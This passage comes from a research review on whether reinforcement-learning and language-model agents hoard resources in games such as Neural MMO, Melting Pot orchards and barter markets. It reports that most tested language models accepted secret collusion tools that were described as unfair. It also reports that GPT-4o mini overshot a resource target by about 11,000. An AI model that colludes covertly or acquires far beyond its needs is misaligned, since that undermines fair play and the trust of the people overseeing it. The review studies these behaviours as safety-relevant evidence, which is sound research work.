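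The same paper shows that the trained agents fell far short of good play. On the standard small maps, a hand-written program that searched for the best route to food and water lived 252 ticks on average, against 132 for the trained forager. On the large maps, the figures were 3,224 and 356. Agents that had not mastered foraging are unlikely to have learned the value of extra equipment, such as a spare bow.

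### Full bags in 2022

Competition entrants chose their own networks and training rewards, so a behavior that most entries shared would more likely come from the game than from one team's design. But the organizers scored survival, kills and completed tasks, so evidence about how agents accumulated goods comes mostly from descriptions of how the agents worked.

*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* describes a competition that drew 1,651 submissions. Sixteen teams of eight agents shared a map and earned points only for survival and kills, not for goods. Agents kept weapons and healing items and sold other goods because they were running out of inventory space. They asked higher prices for higher-level items.

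This fits the scoring rule, since a weapon wins points and a potion keeps its owner alive, but a second hat does neither. Agents sold goods to make room in their bags. An agent with a full bag should take almost any price for goods it would otherwise destroy, so the sales are poor evidence that agents wanted gold.

A price that follows an item's level also looks more like a rule that a person wrote than one that a network learned. If entrants did write it, the prices reflect what the entrants thought the goods were worth rather than anything the agents learned.

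### Sixty-three tasks in 2023

The next competition scored agents on assigned tasks instead. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (Choe, Sullivan and Suárez, 2024) lists all 63 evaluation tasks. Of these, 44 concern items, eight skills, five the market, three fighting and two exploration. The remaining task is to survive all 1,024 ticks. In 34 of the item tasks, the agent must equip something, such as a level-3 bow or a complete set of armour with a weapon and ammunition. The market tasks include earning 100 gold, making a profit of 100 and hoarding 100.

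These tasks gave gold more uses than it had in 2022. For example, an agent that needs a hat can buy one instead of fighting for it.

Choe and colleagues evaluated entries in two stages. First, each entry filled all 128 places on the map with copies of its agent. Then nine entries shared the maps, with 14 agents each. The table shows how often agents completed their tasks and how four designs treated gold and gifts in training.

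| Entry | Among copies of itself | Against rivals | Treatment of gold in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeru (joint winner) | 17.09% | 25.21% | No giving; reward for game events, including buying and selling |
| Yao Feng (joint winner) | 16.56% | 24.88% | No giving; reward for gaining gold, penalty for losing it |
| Saidinesh | 10.65% | 12.56% | Bonus for giving away items or gold |
| Organizers' baseline | 5.98% | 6.39% | Giving allowed; no reward for holding gold |

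The winners scored higher in the second stage because most of their rivals were weaker than copies of themselves. Even so, the best score was equivalent to completing about 16 of the 63 tasks.

As a check, the organizers also ranked 86 submissions by how long their agents lived. The rank correlation with task completion was 0.91, so lifespan accounts for about 83% of the variation in the task rankings. Agents that live longer have more time to finish a task, and a good network probably helps them both survive and finish tasks. Either way, the entries differed mainly in general competence. If a few entries found a use for spare goods that did not also prolong life, it barely affected the ranking.

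### Paid to save, paid to trade

Both winning entries removed the actions for giving away items and gold. This made sense because the organizers scored each agent separately, and a gift could only help another agent. But removing these actions also affects how much gold agents keep. Agents in training try actions partly at random, and one random gift can give away all of an agent's gold. Without giving, a living agent loses gold only by buying something. Two agents with the same interest in gold could therefore end up with different amounts because only one of them was able to give it away.

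Yao Feng also stopped agents from attacking neutral NPCs, because such fights often got them killed. NPCs carry gold, so this removed a source of it. The same entry's reward for changes in gold matters more. Suppose the agent receives β for each coin it gains and loses β for each coin it spends. If it gains a coin now and spends it n ticks later, the net bonus is

β − γ^n·β = β(1 − γ^n)

With γ = 0.99, the agent keeps about 0.10β of the bonus if it spends the coin after 10 ticks, 0.39β after 50 and 0.87β after 200. If it never spends the coin, it keeps the full β. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for delaying purchases, whatever its task.

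The bonus also means that each purchase must help the agent more to be worthwhile. Suppose completing the task is worth 1, β is 0.01 per unit of gold, and a 5-gold ration would raise the chance of completing the task by three percentage points. An agent with no other use for its gold should buy the ration, but with the bonus, buying gains 0.03 and loses 0.05, so the agent keeps its gold.

Preventing useless purchases is a sensible aim, and the entry won, but the bonus trains the agents to hoard. If they finish an episode with a lot of gold, the explanation is β, and an observer who did not know the training reward could easily mistake the hoarding for a general drive to acquire. The agents may also keep the habit in evaluation, where there is no bonus, as the key collectors in the maze experiments did.

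Takeru's builders, Jianming Gao and Yunkun Li, used a reward with nearly the opposite effect on gold. It encouraged agents to cause more game events, such as doing damage, consuming items, and buying and selling. Frequent trading by these agents would not show that trade helped with their tasks, because training rewarded the trading itself. Holding little gold would not show that they wanted little, either.

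In the third entry, Saidinesh Pola tried to encourage coordination by rewarding agents 0.03 for giving items or gold to others and 0.01 for harvesting. An agent could earn both rewards by harvesting something and giving it away, and unless the rewards were capped, two agents could have earned them repeatedly by passing one coin back and forth. If these agents held few goods, that would mostly be an effect of the giving reward.

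The entries therefore differ in the rewards they received for handling gold as well as in what they learned about it. To test whether agents accumulate gold because it is useful, a researcher would have to leave out all three kinds of bonus.

### Worthless or undiscovered?

Useful trade seems to have been rare. The entrant Pola saw agents fail to use their gold, and Yao Feng tried to stop them wasting it. Surpluses may have been worth little, in which case agents that ignored them were playing well. But if surpluses were valuable and the learners never discovered this, we can't infer from the agents' lack of gold what a more capable agent would do.

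Short lives make saving less worthwhile. In the 2021 version, which had no gold, agents that had learned to fight lived 52 ticks on average on the small maps. If the risk of dying is the same at every tick, such an agent has a 38% chance of surviving another 50 ticks and a 2% chance of surviving another 200. The hand-written forager lived 252 ticks on average, which raises those chances to 82% and 45%, so a coin kept for a later emergency would be worth far more to it. Agents in the 2023 competition often died early too, and it was common for only about a tenth of them to be alive in the last quarter of an episode. A surplus can therefore be nearly worthless to an agent that plays badly, even where the rules make it valuable to a good player.

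The close finish of the two winners also suggests that gold mattered little. One design discouraged spending and the other encouraged trade, yet their scores against rivals differed by only a third of a percentage point. This is weak evidence because the entries differed in many other ways. For example, only Yao Feng's network had a memory.

The best evidence that learners overlooked something valuable comes from Takeru. Gao and Li found that the reward for game events clearly helped agents learn various tasks, and they singled out using gold as a skill that made hard tasks easier. Only five of the 63 tasks are about the market, so gold presumably helped agents get what they needed for other tasks. But the same reward also covered fighting and consuming items, and Gao and Li give no separate figure for gold. Yao Feng tried the organizers' version of this reward and did not find it very useful.

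The two explanations can also reinforce each other, because gold is worth something only if other agents sell. Agents don't learn to collect gold for buying while nobody sells, or to sell while nobody buys. Each agent may be responding sensibly to the others, even though all of them would be better off with a working market.

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, give a clearer case of a learner that misses the value of a stock of resources. They used a version of Neural MMO in which agents could not starve to death. Each agent's food and water levels ranged from 0 to 1, fell by 0.02 per step and rose by 0.1 with each harvest. Agents got a reward only when the lower of the two levels rose, and the reward equaled the size of the rise. Forests and lakes were far apart, and agents started in the middle of the map, which had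 no food or water.

Suppose both meters are empty. An agent that drinks gets no reward, because its food is still at zero. If it takes one drink and walks to the forest, the water is gone after five steps. It has to fill up at the lake, which takes about ten harvests with no reward, and then reach the forest within 50 steps. Each bite there raises the lower meter and earns a reward. The rules make a large stock of water valuable, but the agent earns nothing from it until it has carried the stock across the map.

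A lone agent never learned this, so it stayed in the barren middle and got no reward. In a team, agents shared their stocks and rewards, so one could gather food while another fetched water, and neither had to learn to carry a reserve across the map. Teams of two, three or four did best. In larger teams, agents got in each other's way, and in a team of nine, two drifted back to the middle late in the episode. Radke and colleagues prove that when a team splits its reward equally, each agent's share depends less on its own actions as the team grows. If 2022 entrants trained their teams of eight on a shared reward, the same problem would have made it harder for an agent to learn which of its items had helped.

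This experiment shows that a reinforcement learner in this game can overlook a stock with a clear use, after 15 million steps of training in each of eight runs. The 2023 competition entries had a similar amount of training, between 15 and 22 million steps. But agents in the competitions got rewards for many other things, so the experiment does not settle what happened there.

Suárez and colleagues also noted that teammates in the 2022 competition specialized only a little. They blame the survival objective for this and for the game systems that even the top entries left unused. If they are right, trade was not worth learning under that objective, and better-chosen goals would lead agents to trade.

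The 2023 competition partly tested that idea. Its tasks rewarded agents for equipping, harvesting and selling things, but the best entries still failed three times out of four, so the objective was not the only obstacle. For 2023, the evidence favours the explanation that trade was valuable but agents had not discovered this, because a working market could have supplied the goods that most tasks called for. The question remains open for 2022, because agents scored on survival and kills may have had little to gain from one more item.

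### Longer training

If learners had run out of time, longer training should help. Choe, Sullivan and Suárez tested this with Meta MMO, a set of smaller games built from Neural MMO's parts. They trained agents based on a winning 2023 design for 100 million steps on a single game, or 400 million across several, about five to 25 times as much training as the competition entries got. Agents survived longer and used more of the game's systems as training went on, as one would expect if those systems had always been useful and agents needed time to learn that.

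Task completion was still below 16%. That figure is not comparable with the 25.21% from 2023, because the rivals had also received the longer training. But Choe and colleagues describe the best Neural MMO agents as proficient at only a few tasks and unable to reach high levels or play well as a team.

Their baseline also rewards agents for gold, along with health, experience, attack and defence. The trained agents are free to download, so researchers might well start with them to study accumulation without training new ones. Those agents would have Yao Feng's problem, since their training rewarded them for acquiring gold whatever their task.

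Meta MMO agents, like those in the 2023 competition, receive their game or task as an input from the start, so training on several games gives them no more reason to value a general-purpose good than an agent with one goal has. The smaller games have no items or market. Teammates spread out over the food tiles in King of the Hill, which has foraging, but moved in tight groups in Sandwich, which does not. This contrast fits the 2019 result that agents scatter when food is scarce, though the games also differ in map size, team size and scripted enemies.

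The order of training tasks may matter as much as the amount. Choe and colleagues noted in 2023 that practising directly on equipping high-level items would not help, because agents could not yet do the steps leading up to it. The organizers had planned a separate track for designing better task sequences, but dropped it after losing 90% of their promised computing and technical support. *Syllabus* (2024) has since applied automatic curricula, which choose training tasks as the agent learns, to Neural MMO 2.0 with 128 agents. Nearly all its methods come from single-agent games, where the value of a skill doesn't depend on whether other agents have learned to trade.

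Training time is much less of a constraint in newer versions. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* trains networks of two to three million parameters on Neural MMO at 500,000 to a million steps per second. The 2023 entries had eight hours to train on one graphics processor, and the same training would take less than a minute at this speed. A billion steps, the amount of training the AI Economist's agents got with taxes, would take about half an hour at most. If agents still left their gold unspent after a billion steps, with no bonus for holding it, lack of practice would be a much weaker explanation.

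## Experiments on shared stocks and barter

Neural MMO agents might have learned to use their gold with more training. In the orchard environment that became Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, training at first made a whole group of agents poorer.

### Twelve agents in an orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained twelve agents to collect apples, which grew back faster when other apples remained nearby. The apples regrew two to ten times as fast as under the rules Melting Pot later used. Each agent learned independently with DQN. An agent could fire a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. Apples were the only source of reward, so the shooter gained nothing directly from a hit and lost a little time aiming.

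One agent's reward reveals little about the state of a shared resource, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures of the whole group:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the group collects per step.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500. A group that picks everything at a steady rate in the first half gets about 250.
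- Equality is one minus the Gini index. If one agent collects 100 apples and the other eleven collect 20 each, equality is 0.77. If one agent collects them all, it is 0.08.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, so it also gives the number of harvesters the orchard has to support.

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest apples sustainably, although a player moving at random there sometimes strips every apple. For the group experiments, Perolat and colleagues used a larger map that one agent could not strip but several easily could.

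Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes the agents wandered, picked the apples they came across and left plenty standing. Then they became good at finding apples, and the stock collapsed. About 500 steps into an episode, no apples remained for others to regrow from. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random.

After about 1,500 episodes the harvest began to recover, because agents had learned that hitting a rival with the time-out beam leaves more apples for the shooter. With some agents always in time-out, the apples had time to grow back, and efficiency ended slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often emptied the orchard before the episode ended.

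Melting Pot's baseline agents had the same problem. On Commons Harvest: Open, Leibo and colleagues report an average reward of 16 for agents trained on their own reward, compared with 30 for players that moved at random. Agents trained on the group's reward got between 51 and 66.

### A race for apples

This overharvesting does not show a drive to stockpile. Agents are rewarded when they pick an apple and have no inventory, so they gain nothing from holding apples. The only stock is the fruit on the trees, and the agents depleted it, whereas an agent that wanted a large stock for its own sake would have left the apples unpicked.

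The agents may have been responding sensibly to their neighbours, since an apple that one agent leaves is usually picked by another. Or they may have failed to learn that picking the last apples leaves them with less fruit hundreds of steps later. The lone agent learned restraint with the same algorithm, which favours the first explanation, though its map was smaller and only its own actions could cause a shortage.

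Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, found evidence that slow feedback matters too. They trained five agents in a similar orchard, Harvest, where the beam fined its target instead of removing it. Ordinary agents again failed to sustain the apples. Hughes and colleagues then changed what the agents were rewarded for:

u_i = r_i − α/(N−1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

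Here r_i is the agent's reward from the game, N is the number of agents, and each e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count less. The α term acts like envy, reducing the agent's reward when others are ahead of it, and the β term acts like guilt, reducing its reward when it is ahead of others. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, an agent that trails all four others by one apple loses 5 per step, while an agent that leads them all by one apple loses 0.05.

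In Harvest, one envious agent out of five was enough to raise the group's return, apple consumption and sustainability considerably. Guilt helped only a little there, even when all five agents felt it, but it worked well in Cleanup, where players must clean a river before apples can grow. Hughes and colleagues attribute the gains partly to timing. An envious agent loses reward while its neighbours are overharvesting, so it fines them immediately, and they don't have to work out that picking now causes a shortage later.

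Some later agents did much better in the orchard. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a test on Commons Harvest: Open in which five copies of a trained agent shared the map with two bots that exploit restraint. The average score was 1.63, on a scale where 0 matches the worst Melting Pot baseline and 1 the best. A high reward is good evidence of restraint here, since a group can only eat many apples by leaving some to regrow. But the score comes from the best of ten training runs, so it shows what the method can achieve but not how often its agents overharvest.

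### Keeping others out

Perolat and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent can defend part of the orchard, in one experiment by letting only one of the twelve agents use the beam. That agent took over a territory, drove the others away and kept the apple stock inside healthy, while the other eleven stripped most of the map. The agent with the beam moved around a smaller area than the others and collected more apples.

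The guarded trees are the closest thing in these experiments to an accumulated stock, and their value is instrumental. The agent showed no sign of accumulating to excess, since it held a small area and didn't spread over the map. But this may be because a larger territory would have been harder to guard. A researcher could test this by making guarding easier and seeing whether the territory grows beyond what one agent can harvest.

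In the next experiment all twelve agents had the beam, and Perolat and colleagues varied the walls. Some maps had four regions with a single entrance each, one had extra entrances, and one had no interior walls. The easier it was to keep others out, the more unequal the harvests became. The first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually disappeared where the regions were equally rich, but the others never caught up where one region had denser apples. Early learners had no such advantage on maps with several entrances or no walls.

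All the agents on a map had the same algorithm and the same abilities, so differences in greed can't explain who ended up with the most. The order in which they learned and the shape of the map mattered more. Melting Pot's scores also suggest that agents trained on their own reward do better on maps with rooms that one player can guard. Leibo and colleagues report that these agents scored between 51 and 99 on Commons Harvest: Closed, which has such rooms, and 16 on the open map.

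Perolat and colleagues estimated how an agent late in training would fare with and without the beam used to exclude others, for every possible mix of shooters and peaceful agents among the twelve. Using the beam was always better for the individual, so all twelve would end up shooting, but the group would have collected the most with five shooters and seven peaceful agents.

### Apples for bananas

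Agents have an inventory in the barter environment that Melting Pot later adopted as Fruit Market. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained 16 agents there, ten of which played in each 1,000-step episode. Half were apple farmers and half banana farmers.

An apple farmer standing on a ripe apple tree always harvests two apples at the next step. On a banana tree it has only a 5% chance per step of getting two bananas, so it waits 20 steps on average. It gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For banana farmers, these figures are reversed. A harvested tree takes 50 steps to bear fruit again, and walking reduces an agent's reward by 0.25 per tile. An agent that hasn't eaten for 30 steps is hungry and loses 1 per step until it eats.

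Agents trade by choosing one of 18 offers, which range from "three apples for one banana" to "one apple for three bananas" and include the reverse of each. Even the worst of these prices is better for an apple farmer than eating its crop, because three apples give a reward of 3 and one banana gives 8. The rules therefore don't fix a price, but the agents settled on one banana per apple when both trees were equally common, and on two bananas for three apples when apple trees were twice as common.

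Johanson and colleagues then varied the number of trees from a fifth to five times the normal number, and trained new agents for each setting. Scarce fruit traded at higher prices and plentiful fruit at lower ones, as supply and demand would predict. The results fit that prediction less well when the reward for fruit changed. When banana farmers got up to five times the usual reward for an apple, they did not give more bananas for apples, and apple farmers did not grow more. The amount of fruit an agent gathers is therefore only a rough guide to what the fruit is worth.

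Penalizing movement had a clearer effect. With no penalty for walking, agents harvested almost the same number of apples whatever the price, because they had no reason to stop. With a penalty of 1 per tile, trade almost disappeared, because agents incurred too much penalty while learning to trade. Trade returned when Johanson and colleagues added a marketplace, a fixed spot that always buys and sells at a set price. Agents then harvested more apples when the price was higher and left distant trees alone when it was low.

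### What agents did with unsold fruit

Agents mostly ate fruit that they couldn't sell at a good price. When apple trees were five times as common as normal, apple farmers ate about a third of their apples. When banana trees were very rare, they sold almost none.

In one set of experiments, walls divided the map into an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a neutral region between them. Agents couldn't cross the walls but could trade over them. Johanson and colleagues list how much fruit each neutral agent grew, bought, ate and sold. Subtracting what an agent ate and sold from what it grew and bought shows that it had little fruit left at the end of an episode.

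| Trees in the neutral region, compared with normal | Neutral agents that bought fruit to resell | Average reward | Fruit left at the end, per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 of 8 | 1,797 | 4.9 |
| Three quarters | 0 of 8 | 1,562 | 4.8 |
| Half | 0 of 8 | 1,065 | 2.9 |
| A quarter | 5 of 8, one of them late in training | 973 | 3.9 |
| A tenth | 6 of 8 | 709 | 4.8 |

Each agent handled between about 190 and 440 pieces of fruit per episode and had four or five left over, which is 3% or less. Offers go up to three pieces of each fruit and harvests come in pairs, so an agent would have about that many in hand between one trade and the next. These agents had no use for fruit after step 1,000 and learned to have little left by then.

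### Merchants

The second column of the table shows that agents learned to carry goods between places. When the neutral region had a quarter of its usual trees, neutral agents could buy three apples for one banana on one side and sell two apples for three bananas on the other, turning one banana into 4.5. An apple farmer could eat a banana for a reward of 8, or make this round trip with it once and eat the resulting bananas for a reward of 36, minus a few points for walking.

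The apple farmers that learned early to act as merchants bought about half the apples they sold. Johanson and colleagues report that merchants earned 22% more than other farmers among neutral apple farmers, and 32% more among banana farmers. Merchants did not emerge when trees were more plentiful, probably because growing fruit was then easier than buying it. They also didn't emerge on a map without walls, where any agent could walk to the region with the better price. Agents on that map already earned more than comparable merchants, so they may not have lost any income by not becoming merchants.

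Agapiou and colleagues expected a trader to need a larger inventory than a farmer, and the amounts of fruit left at the end of an episode are consistent with that. In the quarter-trees setting, the four agents that became merchants early finished with 4.3 to 6.0 pieces. The two banana farmers and one apple farmer that never bought fruit to resell finished with 2.3 to 3.2, so the agents with the most left over were the ones using their stock best.

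The merchants still used little of their wealth for trade. The most successful apple merchant in that setting traded about 19 of its 161 bananas for apples and ate 140. One reason may be that a trip needs little capital, since four bananas buy twelve apples. Another may be that a merchant needs partners on both sides with fruit to exchange. The tables don't show how much the merchants carried in the middle of an episode, when their stock would have been largest.

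### Hunger as a reason to carry food

Johanson and colleagues plot the contents of agents' bags in one experiment, which covers the first tenth of training and removes the penalty for hunger. Agents avoided almost all of the penalty when it was in place, but without it they earned much less and hardly traded. The researchers' first version of the game, from 2018, had no hunger penalty, and agents failed to trade there too.

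Without hunger, agents carried less than one piece of each fruit on average, because they ate everything as soon as they picked it. An agent with an empty bag learns nothing from making an offer, since the rules cancel any offer it can't fulfil. Apple farmers also spent most of their time on the slow banana harvest, so they had few apples to sell. With hunger, agents carried some spare fruit as insurance, and their random offers occasionally let them trade it for something better.

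To separate the two causes, Johanson and colleagues ran a third version without hunger in which farmers could harvest only their own crop. Trade emerged, but more slowly, and agents began carrying extra fruit at about the same time as they began trading, so both causes seem to have played a part.

In the version with hunger, agents kept a small surplus for one reason and then discovered another use for it, so the surplus had option value before any agent learned of that use. This may also explain the idle gold in Neural MMO, since agents that never keep a surplus can't discover its uses.

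Trade also depended on the exchange mechanism and the learning algorithm. When Johanson and colleagues replaced offers with actions for dropping fruit or handing it to a neighbour, the agents tried these actions briefly and then stopped. An agent that gives away an apple loses a reward, and the other agent doesn't have to give anything back. When the researchers replaced V-MPO with the older A2C, agents never learned to trade, and half never learned to do better than standing still and going hungry.

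Another variant let agents accept a nearby offer with a single action. In all 14 runs, one group of farmers learned to make offers and the other to accept them, and the price moved in favour of the group making offers. With equal numbers of trees, banana farmers earned almost 1,500 per episode and apple farmers just over 1,000. Accepting was easier to learn, so the quicker learners ended up poorer, unlike the first agents to defend a region in the orchard, who ended up richer.

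### Tokens, walls and gifts

Most other work on Melting Pot reports only rewards. This matters little in the orchard, where reward is the number of apples eaten, but in worlds where agents hold resources, rewards alone may not show what the agents did.

In *marl-jax*, Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2023) compared IMPALA, a standard learning method, with OPRE, which is designed for playing with unfamiliar partners. They used the "in the Matrix" games, where players collect tokens that set their strategy in the next encounter. OPRE did better in all five rock-paper-scissors scenarios, and IMPALA in all ten Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios. During training on the Prisoner's Dilemma, IMPALA's average score was 107 and OPRE's was 38.

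Each encounter in that game pays 3 to both players if they fully cooperate and 1 if they both fully defect. A total of 107 could come from about 36 encounters of full cooperation or 107 of full defection, and readers cannot tell from it how many tokens the players collected. Scores also depend heavily on the partners. In Externality Mushrooms, the same IMPALA agents averaged 548 in one scenario and 13 in another.

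In Territory, reward better reflects what agents own. Each claimed wall yields an average reward of 0.01 per step, so a reward of 100 over 1,000 steps means the player held ten walls on average. The total doesn't show whether the player painted unclaimed walls or took them from a rival.

In Gift Refinements, too, reward alone doesn't show whether players gave tokens to each other. Tokens multiply when given, so a group that ate more tokens than it picked up must have been giving, and a researcher needs to count pickups as well as reward to detect this. Johanson and colleagues' farmers wouldn't hand over fruit without a guaranteed return. If agents in Gift Refinements behaved the same way, they would eat their raw tokens, and the number eaten would match the number picked up.

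The table shows which experiments recorded holdings.

| Experiments | Can agents hold goods? | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues, orchard | No | Apples collected, time-outs, positions |
| Hughes and colleagues, Harvest and Cleanup | No | Reward, apples eaten, sustainability, cleaning |
| Johanson and colleagues, Fruit Market | Yes | Bag contents early in training, then fruit grown, bought, eaten and sold |
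| Mehta and colleagues, "in the Matrix" games | Yes | Reward only |
| 2023 Melting Pot contest | In some worlds | Reward only |

### The 2023 contest and later work

Twenty-three teams entered the 2023 Melting Pot contest. In the final phase, each team could submit up to three entries. The organizers tested these on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen, mostly for 80 episodes per entry, and rescaled the rewards so that 0 matched the worst baseline and 1 the best.

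Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, analysed these results with a statistical model that estimates an agent's abilities from its score in each scenario and that scenario's demands. Some low-scoring entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation than entries above them. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation. The contest's organizers also reported that the winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to specific worlds.

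The ranking is therefore poor evidence of what agents learn to acquire. If a person wrote the rule for how many walls or tokens to take, the amount taken reflects that person's view of the game, as the prices did in the 2022 Neural MMO competition.

Researchers developing new training methods have tended to choose worlds without lasting assets. In *RPM*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained agents alongside saved copies of earlier policies so that they met a wider range of partners. This raised their performance with unfamiliar players by up to 402% on average. The researchers tested the method on Clean Up and five coordination or dilemma games, including Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses the same six worlds. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st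 Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) is more relevant to resource accumulation. It uses four worlds, selected by how much earlier models' scores had varied, including Territory: Inside Out and two versions of Commons Harvest with rooms that players can defend.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies goals about the order of events, but it makes the most useful change for studying surpluses. In its version of Commons Harvest: Partnership, each of four players has to collect an apple at some point and never be zapped. The hand-written reward for this goal gives a player 1 for its first apple and nothing for later ones. The first time a player is zapped, it loses 1 and can earn no further reward. In the two-player version of Territory: Rooms, the first player to claim a wall gets 1, the other loses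 1, and later claims change nothing.

Under these rewards, one apple or one wall is enough, so a researcher could count how many more the agents take. A few extra apples would mean little, since a player picks up any apple it walks across. It would be stronger evidence if a player that already had its apple went into a contested patch for another, where somebody might zap it.

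## Language-model agents in resource worlds

Reinforcement learners begin by acting at random, so whatever they later do with a surplus comes from the world's rewards, the learning algorithm and chance. A language model enters a resource world with habits from its training, in which it learned to predict mostly human-written text and then to follow instructions. Researchers describe the world in a prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, and the model replies with an action. They usually don't train the model further, so it can adapt only by using the record of earlier steps in its prompt.

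When agents trained in a resource world strip an orchard, a researcher can look for the cause in the rules, the discount factor or the length of training. Language-model agents may instead do it because of the text they learned from, their later tuning or the wording of the prompt, so they could hoard in a world that never rewarded hoarding. Such hoarding would be closer to the safety worry than anything the trained agents did, but also harder to explain.

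The prompt is a separate problem, because an agent told to get rich is following instructions when it piles up coins. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) measured the effect of such an instruction in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. They offered twelve models a secret advantage over the other players in two games, either a private channel to a partner or a strategic hint. These tools weren't resources to accumulate, but an agent accepts one for the same reason it might save coins, because it could help later. Although the offer described the tool as unfair, ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14% and DeepSeek-R1's from 100% to 24%, while the eight open-weight models answered as before.

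### Alice, Bob and the tax collector

*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) gives the most direct comparison between the two kinds of agent. Dizaji built the same economy twice. In the first version, six reinforcement learners gather wood, stone and iron in an extension of Gather-Trade-Build, and any two of these make a house. Three agents are experts, and the other three are novices who cannot build until they have bought enough skill from an expert.

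The second version uses Concordia, a software library for simulations with language-model characters. Alice, Bob and Ellen are the experts, and Charlie, Dorothy and Jim are the novices. Each character describes its intended action in words, and another language-model agent, the game master, determines what happens and sets the taxes. The characters choose actions by answering what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person would do, rather than by maximising a reward.

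Dizaji ran both versions under the three governing systems used in the study of shared language: agents direct their own taxes, vote on how to spend them, or leave the choice to the government. The reinforcement learners built the most houses relative to their trades in houses and skill when they voted. The language-model agents never did best under voting. When the game master aimed for equality, they seemed to build slightly more houses and trade slightly more skill if it alone decided how to spend the taxes. When it aimed for productivity, they built and traded most if they directed their own taxes.

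The disagreement means little because Dizaji ran only one simulation per setting, and compared ratios for the reinforcement learners but counts for the language-model agents. Dizaji also warns that the learners may not have finished learning, and reports one hallucination (an invented fact) in the language-model summaries.

The results provide even less evidence about accumulation. The setup describes the characters as trading and building to earn income, so the prompt already directed them toward wealth. The software tracked every character's inventory, but Dizaji's plots show only building and trading, with no count of unused materials. The sale of skill also gives novices little reason to save, since buyers as well as sellers earn income from the trade.

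*LLM Economist* (2025) uses more agents and a simpler economy. A hundred agents with different personas decide how much to work, and a language-model planner sets their taxes. All of them run on one model with 8 billion parameters. Skills are fixed and there is no trade, so the agents have no resources such as wood to stockpile. The design is better suited to studying how people respond to taxes than to studying surpluses.

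### Eleven thousand above target

Over-collection is easier to see when an agent's needs are bounded, because there is an amount at which it should stop. Pihlakas and Pyykkö tested GPT-4o mini in the grid worlds where they had tested reinforcement learners. In each world, the model had a 400-step practice episode in which it saw its rewards, then a 400-step test episode in which it didn't. The table shows average scores per step.

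| World | Random moves | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food without an upper limit | 0.85 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Penalty for too much or too little food | −90.75 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| The same for food and drink | −181.76 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and drink, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
| Two agents sharing one food tile | −87.45 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

GPT-4o mini matched the hand-written rules when more food was always better, but did worse than random moves when it had to stop eating. Like DQN, it probably overate. It did much better at sharing, where no trained agent scored above −80, but that world had no penalty for overeating. Each world was also tested only once, which is very little evidence.

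*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removes the map, leaving the model only numbers to manage. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were each given ten runs of 100 steps on each task. In one task, the model keeps a level in its simulated body near a target of 100. Random changes push the level up and down, and the model chooses how much to eat. Eating can't lower the level, so when it is too high the model has to wait. Both models mostly kept the level near the target. With two levels to manage, each with its own food, both often raised one level far beyond its target.

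In one run, GPT-4o mini handled both levels well for about 40 steps, then kept eating for the second level as that level rose, and finished 227 above the target. In another run, it ate 15 units at step 31, then 20, then 25, and kept adding five with a few pauses. At step 99 it ate 325 units, and the second level was almost 11,000 above its target of 100, while the first stayed close to its target.

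In this task, the researchers neither asked the model to accumulate resources nor rewarded it for doing so. The prompt tells the model to "optimise for the best rewards" and mentions a range around the target within which deviations go unpunished, but it doesn't mention survival or wealth. The model saw its reward after every step, and the rewards got worse as it overshot the target.

A series that rises by five each time looks like a pattern the model is continuing, not necessarily a desire for food. Its developers first trained it to predict the next item in a pattern. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this kind of self-imitation as one of several possible causes, along with a default towards getting more of everything, difficulty balancing two objectives, and gradual drift during long, repetitive tasks. They don't settle on one. Because the model can play well from the current numbers alone,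 researchers could test for self-imitation by removing the history of its moves. If the runaway eating stopped, self-imitation would be the most likely cause. If it continued, a default towards more would seem more likely.

GPT-4o mini's behavior in a third task is evidence against a general tendency to take resources. The model harvested potatoes, which regrew faster when more remained. In one run it took only two to four potatoes per step while the supply stayed at its maximum of 20, so it could have eaten more at no loss. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake and harvested too much for the potatoes to regrow well.

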